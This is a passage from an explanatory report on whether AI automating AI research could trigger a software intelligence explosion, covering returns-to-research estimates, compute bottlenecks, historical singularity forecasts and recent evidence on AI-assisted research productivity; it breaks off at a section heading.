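Because intelligence has no agreed unit, most recent models follow the efficiency of AI software, meaning the work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. They adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. If *A* is efficiency and *E* is research effort, the rate of improvement is proportional to

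*A*<sup>1−*b*</sup> × *E*<sup>*a*</sup>

The number *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* were zero, a fixed research staff could keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. The larger *b* is, the sooner that growth slows. The number *a* measures how well researchers work in parallel. When *a* is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate one another's work.

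Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* makes the rate of improvement proportional to *A*<sup>1+*a*−*b*</sup>. This is the growth equation again, with *k* equal to 1 + *a* − *b*. Growth accelerates only if *a* is larger than *b*, that is, if the ratio *r* = *a*/*b* exceeds 1.

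This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the total research makes the software 2.8 times as efficient. The AI workforce then grows by more than the research did, so the next doubling comes sooner even though ideas get harder to find. If *r* is 0.7, ideas also get harder to find, but the workforce grows only 1.6-fold, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

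### Estimates of *r*

When efficiency grows steadily, *r* equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and research staff growth at about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their compound rates gives an *r* of 1.07. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that both triple each year, so *r* is exactly 1.

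Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took the same approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected efficiency gains from several fields. The computing power needed for training halved every 16 months in image recognition and, by their estimate, about every six months in language models. They concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated the feedback loop with a fixed stock of computers in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for separate branches of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated it from computer chess. The table shows Tadepalli's comparison of the figures.

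| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | Not given | 1–4 |

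Most central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values on both sides of it. The figure for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion. But the inputs are so uncertain that the ranges may be too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. If research effort triples each year, the first figure implies an *r* of about 0.4 and the second about 2.1.

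These estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover. Some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on larger computers, in which case *r* would be lower if computing power stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which is a rough guide to the work done inside companies.

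Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if these estimates held. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Efficiency becomes infinite in the formula less than two months later, so the formula must fail before then.

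The value of *a* in this example, 1.40, is oddly high, since Tadepalli and Ord both describe *a* as at most 1. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress 2.6-fold, as if researchers never got in one another's way. If *a* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The conclusion still holds, but the example shows that *r* determines only whether growth accelerates, while how fast it accelerates depends on *a* and *b* separately.

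### Before AI does all the research

The threshold of *r* = 1 applies once AI does all the research. Tadepalli finds that while people still do part of it, two things must improve fast enough: efficiency, as before, and capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Without gains in capability, the tasks left to people limit progress. But if capability grows and efficiency doesn't, the same computers are spread over more tasks, with less AI labour for each.

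Tadepalli measures capability by how many hours a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI models complete half the time. The central assumptions imply that each doubling of this time automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. Capability is then well above its threshold of 1, at 3.45, while efficiency is barely above it, at 1.07. Both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli says that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect how much the published figures disagree. The rate of efficiency progress is the input most worth measuring, since knowing it would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent.

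Cunningham and colleagues test the same period differently, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider even that figure too high, so progress probably did not sustain its own acceleration over that period. They also think the benefit of each point is increasing, which an average over the whole period would hide. Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

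### Whether computing power would hold research back

These calculations assume that research is only thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas on computers. If the number of computers is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

How serious this is depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, and extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Above 1, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. Researchers with few experiments might, for instance, choose better ones or learn more from small ones.

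With an elasticity below 1, there is a limit to how much research can speed up, even with infinitely many thinkers. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives an example with an elasticity of 0.83, where the limit is about 30 times the present pace. If thinking and experiments carry equal weight, the same formula gives a limit of only 2 times the present pace at an elasticity of 0.5, but about 1,000 times at 0.91. Even with a limit of 30, a year's progress could take twelve days, which would be a large break from the trend.

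*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the threshold for each case. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still requires *r* to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, only the share of research effort that comes from thinking benefits from the feedback, so *r* must exceed 2 if that share is half. If it is below 1, an explosion requires *b* to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without help from AI.

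They also made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for leading AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. This test gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

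The second test counted experiments instead of raw computing power. If researchers can learn only from experiments nearly as large as the newest models, each experiment becomes more expensive as the models grow, even though computing gets cheaper. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. In theory an elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

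Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second test. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both results. The first test's elasticity also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

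Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a useful experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more and more experiments on a fixed stock of computers. This doesn't help if experiments must keep up with the largest models, because the same algorithms let companies train more powerful models on the same computers. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But some improvements show their full value only at large scale. One is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers could have undervalued if they had relied on small experiments.

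### Conditions without a verdict

Models of self-improvement can show which conditions would produce runaway progress, but not whether those conditions hold. Different models can also give different impressions of the same evidence. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, feeds its results into two models. With these results, the share of simulations in which better choices alone produce runaway progress rises from 51 to 88 percent in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the other model, by Cunningham and colleagues, self-improvement cannot sustain itself if a third of research spending still goes to people and more than about 30 percent goes to experiments. AI companies do not publish these spending shares.

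More data on past progress would be of limited help in predicting whether growth blows up. Ord shows that this depends on the entire future relationship between intelligence and the rate of improvement, which no finite set of measurements can establish. A value of *r* above 1 today is evidence that progress is accelerating now, but *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion.

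Experiments could settle some of the nearer-term questions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI researchers instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computers or both.

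## Long-run records of economic growth and computing power

The longest record that anyone has used to date a singularity is the size of the human population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates covering almost 2,000 years and fitted a hyperbola to them. If *T* is the number of years left until late 2026, their formula is

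population = 179 billion / *T*<sup>0.99</sup>

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

Von Foerster and his colleagues chose this shape because people can talk to each other and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its growth rate might rise with its size, whereas crowded animals compete for food and their growth slows. The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by only about 7 percent. The researchers calculated that Napoleon, with the figures available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

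They gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
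|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the population was slightly ahead of von Foerster's formula, and a 1987 paper by Umpleby called it "still ahead of schedule". It fell behind in about 1993. Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children, which von Foerster had not allowed for. The growth rate had peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The formula required it to keep rising, to 6 percent by 2010.

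Demographers had objected from the start. One of their points, which The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) repeats, was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is the same kind of limit as Ord's generation time, and it meant the formula had to fail by mid-2025 at the latest.

The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). By 1990, the formula had fitted two thousand years of history and made thirty years of good forecasts, but neither success showed that it would later fail. The evidence that pointed to the failure was in birth rates, which had been falling since the 1960s but were not in the formula.

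### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output might be a better guide than population, because the economy can keep accelerating when families get smaller. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) modelled two million years of world output as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last, rather than as one hyperbola.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
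|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error of this model was 1.7 percent. The best hyperbola missed by 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

Each mode in the table doubles output more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another mode followed with a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson expects a doubling time of days. Even if output doubled only every two weeks, the economy would grow 67-million-fold in a year, so such a mode could not last long.

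The date of the next mode is much less certain, since there are only a handful of past transitions to predict it from. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, gives dates from 1963 to 2162 and a next doubling time between about three weeks and four years.

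The industrial mode is doubtful. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never come close to. Hanson attributed this to a slow transition from farming that was only half complete, but growth has not sped up since he wrote. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took: 40 years up to 1940, then 20, then 15 up to 1975, then 20 again, and more than 20 for the latest.

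In Hanson's model, the Industrial Revolution was a break in the growth trend, and another singularity would be one too. If growth has instead been hyperbolic, the Industrial Revolution was just the point at which a very old acceleration became easy to see. We can't tell from the records which is right, because the early figures are so poor. Nobody measured output in 5000 BC, so the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose figures Hanson uses, worked backwards from population estimates. For most of history, the economic record is therefore the population record with an assumption about income added.

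### Roodman's explosion in 2047

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to the hyperbola with a better statistical model, which includes random shocks, such as epidemics, and so gives a range of possible histories instead of one curve. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model implies that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, which makes *k* about 1.55 in the growth equation of the previous section.

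When the model starts from 2019 output, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup> in the model, because an explosion is almost unavoidable once output is this high. This probability does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the projected date. When Roodman raised or lowered all the early figures by the full margin of uncertainty, the date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. The choice of data matters more. Including prehistory and using annual figures after 1950 gives 2060, and fitting the model to population instead of output gives 2175.

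A more serious problem for Roodman's model is that since 1960 output has fallen lower and lower in the range it predicts. The median explosion date is 2031 with data ending in 2000, but 2047 with data to 2019. One contributor to a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, argues that the model ignores the tendency of slow periods to persist, and that allowing for this would add at least 20 to 40 years.

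Roodman does not believe in infinite output either, because real investment takes time to have effects, people would change how much they save and spend as growth took off, and the energy reaching the Earth is limited. In one simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources. Output still shot up, but it crashed to zero when the resources ran out. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and that it could boom or collapse. The data support this much weaker conclusion far better than they support an "explosion in 2047".

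He also makes the fair point that economists have no simple theory of why income per person in the richest countries has grown so steadily for two centuries, which weakens the case for simply expecting growth to stay at 2 or 3 percent. Standard models produce steady growth because economists assume it. The steadiness itself is also disputed. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages. An economy that starts at 100 and adds 2 every year grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200.

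### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy should look like in the decades before a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 percent a year. In his main example, which *Failed Singularity Model* summarises, machines can replace workers fairly easily and improve by 10 percent a year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, because the fast-improving part of the economy becomes an ever larger share of the whole.

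This account predicts six changes, which Nordhaus looked for in American data up to the early 2010s.

| Expected change | What happened | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, with no acceleration | No |
| Capital takes a larger share of income | Its share rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | The annual fall slowed from 1.5 percent in the 1990s to 0.5 percent | No |
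| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew slightly more slowly than output | No |
| Computers, software and research become a larger share of capital | Their share rose slowly | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent | No |

Even the two positive results implied a distant singularity. In the model, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income, which would happen around 2100 if capital's share kept rising at its post-2000 pace. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His paper came out in 2021, but a draft had circulated since 2015, and the data predate today's AI.

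Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the tests every month. In July 2026 it rated the evidence for a transformation as strong on two of its twelve indicators, mild on four and neutral on six, and found no decisive evidence. The neutral indicators included growth in output and productivity.

The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Both are continuing a rise that began long ago, with no break in trend. They count as strong because the lab compares them with their 2010 levels, so an old trend can score highly just by continuing. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output, reasoning that self-improving machines might eventually produce more from each unit of capital and so lower the ratio. If that is right, one of his four negative results was never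 evidence against a singularity.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, is more optimistic about recent figures. He told Fortune (2026) that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and that the benefits of AI were beginning to show, though he wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes this, attributing the gain mainly to people working fewer hours, as in the recession year of 2009, rather than to rising output, which led the boom of the 1990s.

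Even if Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7 percent is right, it is far below 20 percent. But economic statistics lag behind technological change because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so an intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories could be well under way before it affected national accounts. The records are therefore better evidence against the claim that a singularity has already transformed the economy than against the claim that one is about to start. They are also some evidence against Kurzweil's theory, which, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, implies that income growth should speed up on the way to the singularity.

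### The price of computing and the year 2045

Kurzweil relies mainly on the price of computing. His best-known chart shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, from the mechanical tabulators of 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to microchips. He thought the growth was faster than exponential. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that this number doubled every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001.

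AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he got from this curve to 2045. In simplified form, the calculation goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second.
2. The world will be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times as much, so each year's new computers will perform at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second.
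3. All human brains together also perform about 10<sup>26</sup>. Kurzweil does not consider this enough for a singularity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10<sup>26</sup>. Each year's new computers will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains, and that is the singularity.

AI Impacts objects that the figure of a billion is arbitrary. If machines matching all of humanity in the early 2030s would not transform the world, Kurzweil needs to explain why machines a billion times as powerful would, and why machines a thousand or a million times as powerful would not. It suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened.

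The calculation also mixes flows with stocks. It compares one year's production of computers with all the brains in existence, when it should count all the computers in use. AI Impacts rightly considers this gap minor. If computing power grew as fast as Kurzweil assumes for the 2030s, all the computers ever made would together have only about a quarter more computing power than those made in the latest year.

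A bigger problem is how fast the last step would have to happen. Going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> calculations for the same money takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows about 13 years for them, or one every five months. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) released between 2006 and 2021. They found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the last step would take about 75 years.

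The doubling time has therefore lengthened since 2001, whereas Kurzweil's argument required it to shrink. This is strong evidence against his argument for 2045 but weaker evidence against the date itself, because machines might transform the world with much less than a billion times humanity's computing power.

Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware is useless without software. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. AI Impacts points out that he never compared, in years, this progress with progress in hardware, so he had not shown that the software would be ready in time. He was right that capable software would come, but it came from machine learning instead.

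### The chart of shrinking gaps

Another of Kurzweil's charts plots milestones from the first cells through mammals, primates, language, writing and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes go up in powers of ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which Kurzweil takes as evidence for his law of accelerating returns.

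The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early milestones were arbitrary. The chart includes the appearance of primates because they are our ancestors, and a list of milestones in beetle evolution would be different. Kurzweil answered such complaints with a version based on 15 lists by other people, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The milestones from all 15 lists fall near the same line.

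The 15 lists make it unlikely that Kurzweil picked the events to suit his theory, but all 15 compilers could share a bias toward recent events, which people remember in more detail. Suppose a historian names one milestone from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, and the points form a perfectly straight line. A historian who followed the same rule in 1500 would get the same line, ending in 1500. Kelly argued in 2006 that a chart that counts back from the present always puts the singularity at about the present, whenever somebody draws it.

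The axes limit how far the points can stray, because an event that happened 1,000 years ago can't have a gap of more than 1,000 years after it. On a chart that covers billions of years, a great deal of scatter can look like a trend. The axes don't create the line on their own, though, since milestones exactly a century apart would give a flat row of points. A fairer test would use lists that people drew up centuries ago, to see whether their milestones also crowded towards their own time.

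The physicist Theodore Modis assembled 13 such lists for a 2002 study and, unlike Kurzweil, found that a logistic curve fit the data better than an exponential and that the rate of change had already peaked. In 2021 he added that exponential growth implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years as important as nuclear energy or the transistor, and that he could see none. Recent AI would probably be on a list drawn up today. But the logistic fit has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, since it depends on the same lists, and it is hard to rank an event's importance soon after it happens.

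### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' survey of past technologies tracks measurable quantities, such as the height of buildings or the speed of messages across the Atlantic, which avoids the problem of ranking milestones. The size of a jump is again the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken. Grace and her colleagues examined 38 trends and found ten clear jumps of more than a century. Besides the *Great Eastern* and nuclear weapons, these include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor that worked at far higher temperatures than earlier ones. Another 53 events were smaller or less certain jumps.

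About a third of the trends had at least one of the large jumps. This overstates how common they are, because the researchers looked for trends in which they suspected one. Even in this sample, an average trend had a large jump only about once in a thousand years. Many of the jumps also hardly mattered, such as a very large ship that lost money.

The survey shows that large jumps happen, so nobody can rule out a sudden advance in AI merely because technology usually improves smoothly. But jumps are rare enough that expecting one requires a specific reason, such as the feedback loop in Good's argument. The survey can't be used to test the effect of such a loop, because none of the 38 technologies designed its own successor.

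### Breaks in the record of computing

Computing power has had at least one clear trend break, which Nordhaus dated to around the Second World War in a 2007 study of more than a century of calculating machines. Mechanical calculators had improved slowly, but electronic computers improved quickly from the start. Overall, he found that performance had improved at least 1.7-trillion-fold since people did sums by hand. Nordhaus divides this history into two periods with different rates of improvement, while Kurzweil describes a single curve that gradually steepens. The slower progress of recent graphics processors fits Nordhaus's account better.

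Another break came around 2010, in the amount of computation used to train AI. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who later founded Epoch AI, reported in 2022 that training computation had doubled about every 20 months before the break and about every six months after it. Epoch estimates that the image-recognition network AlexNet took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations to train in 2012, GPT-4 about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2025. These estimates imply a doubling every five months from AlexNet to GPT-4 and every six months from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

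Growth this fast is extraordinary, but the doublings have not kept getting shorter since 2010, so it is exponential and not a blow-up.

Most of this growth also came from higher spending. A doubling every six months is a fourfold increase each year, and cheaper processors account for a factor of only about 1.3. The remaining factor of three comes from larger budgets, longer training runs and chips that specialise in the arithmetic neural networks use. Budgets can't grow this fast for long. If spending alone had to triple every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $2 trillion in seven years. Unless chips start improving much faster, or AI makes the economy grow enough to fund the expansion, the next break in this trend will be a slowdown.

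## Experiments and laboratory records of AI doing AI research

Unlike the technologies in AI Impacts' survey, AI systems now do part of the work that produces their successors, so researchers can look for Good's feedback loop in data. Nearly all the evidence so far is about the loop's first step, whether AI speeds up research at all.

### Trials of programmers

In the best-known controlled trial, AI tools slowed programmers down. In 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools than without them. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent.

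Poor code may have been part of the problem. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer models and more people. METR (2026) reported in February that returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, and their margin of error also included no effect. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because some programmers refused to join if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Others joined but held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are presumably the ones where it helps most.

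Trials like these are therefore getting harder to run just as the effect becomes large enough to matter. The models in the first trial are long out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, because its programmers were wrong even about whether it helped or hindered them.

### Choosing which experiments to run

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, compares people with AI systems on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designs experiments and draws conclusions, but the same coding agent runs all the experiments, so the results don't depend on the participants' own programming skill.

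Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Using the best attempt rather than a typical one favours the humans. But eight tasks are a small sample, and company researchers know their own systems far better than recruits know a test problem.

The efficiency of the best AI systems on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best system in December 2025 would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

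TasteVal matters most for the argument about computing bottlenecks because it provides direct evidence that better thinking can replace some experiments, at least on tasks small enough for dozens of people to attempt. Nobody has shown this for the largest training runs, which no company can afford to repeat 24 times.

The models look weaker on TASTE, a different benchmark with a similar name. Anthropic had a model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers which was better in each of 92 pairs. It estimates that other researchers agree with the resulting answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed 60 percent of the time at its highest effort setting, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The results of the two benchmarks are compatible, because TasteVal measures how well experiments turn out, while TASTE measures agreement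 with researchers, who may be wrong when a model disagrees with them.

### Code, surveys and shares of the work

AI companies have far more data than any trial, but much of it measures what is easy to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

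Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise research output as a whole. Under one standard economic formula, if coding and all other work contribute equally to output, eight times as much code with everything else unchanged multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's models all gave a figure above 2, on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

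Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In October, people at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. These answers came from informal polls in the company's chat program, and METR considered them very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People had answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

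METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview that METR (2026) discusses, four of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. With so few respondents, one changed answer would have moved that share by almost six percentage points.

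It is also unclear what "four times as productive", the figure from Anthropic's staff in the spring, means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition, under which the company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for employees who did four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much. An outside estimate from before Mythos Preview, in *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later.

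Another kind of record is the share of the work that AI does. Anthropic's model reportedly carried out 1 percent of the steps in model development in March 2026 and more than 25 percent in November. How much this speeds up development depends on how long those steps used to take. If all steps take equally long and follow one another, and AI does its quarter of them instantly, development becomes 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. If that quarter consists of quick steps that used to take up 5 percent of the time, the gain is only about 5 percent.

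The share can also understate how much AI speeds up research. A model that does no step alone might still halve the time people need for every step, which would double the speed of research. This is closer to what METR heard from Anthropic staff, who said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people.

OpenAI reports that its models completed real research tasks without help 86 percent of the time when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, succeeded on 80 percent of METR's coding tasks that take people three hours. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written for Noah Smith's newsletter in September 2026, Naam concludes from this comparison that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

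He admits that the two sets of tasks differ. Real tasks may also depend on things that only a colleague knows, which would make them hard for any newcomer to finish alone. But the figures show why autonomy is much harder than assistance. A model with an 86 percent chance of completing each task in a project will complete ten in a row only 22 percent of the time. If a person fixes the failures, the same model saves a great deal of work.

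### Trends in what the models can do

Another approach is to measure the models that the research produces rather than how the research happens. METR first found that models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was closer to three and a half months.

The apparent acceleration looks like a trend break, but part of it may be a statistical artefact, because the measurements are weakest for the most capable models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could no longer measure its ability with any precision.

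Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break more formally. It fitted several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. This is the right kind of test because a flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

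Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its index gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4o 128.8 fourteen months later, a gain smaller than the margin of error on GPT-4's score alone. Progress sped up when reasoning models appeared in late 2024. But people invented these models at a time when AI did little AI research, so although the speedup is evidence that AI progress can accelerate, it isn't evidence that the feedback loop caused it.

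A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total accelerated largely because Anthropic's share of it rose. Similarly, a chart of the best models from all companies could bend upwards when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

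### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

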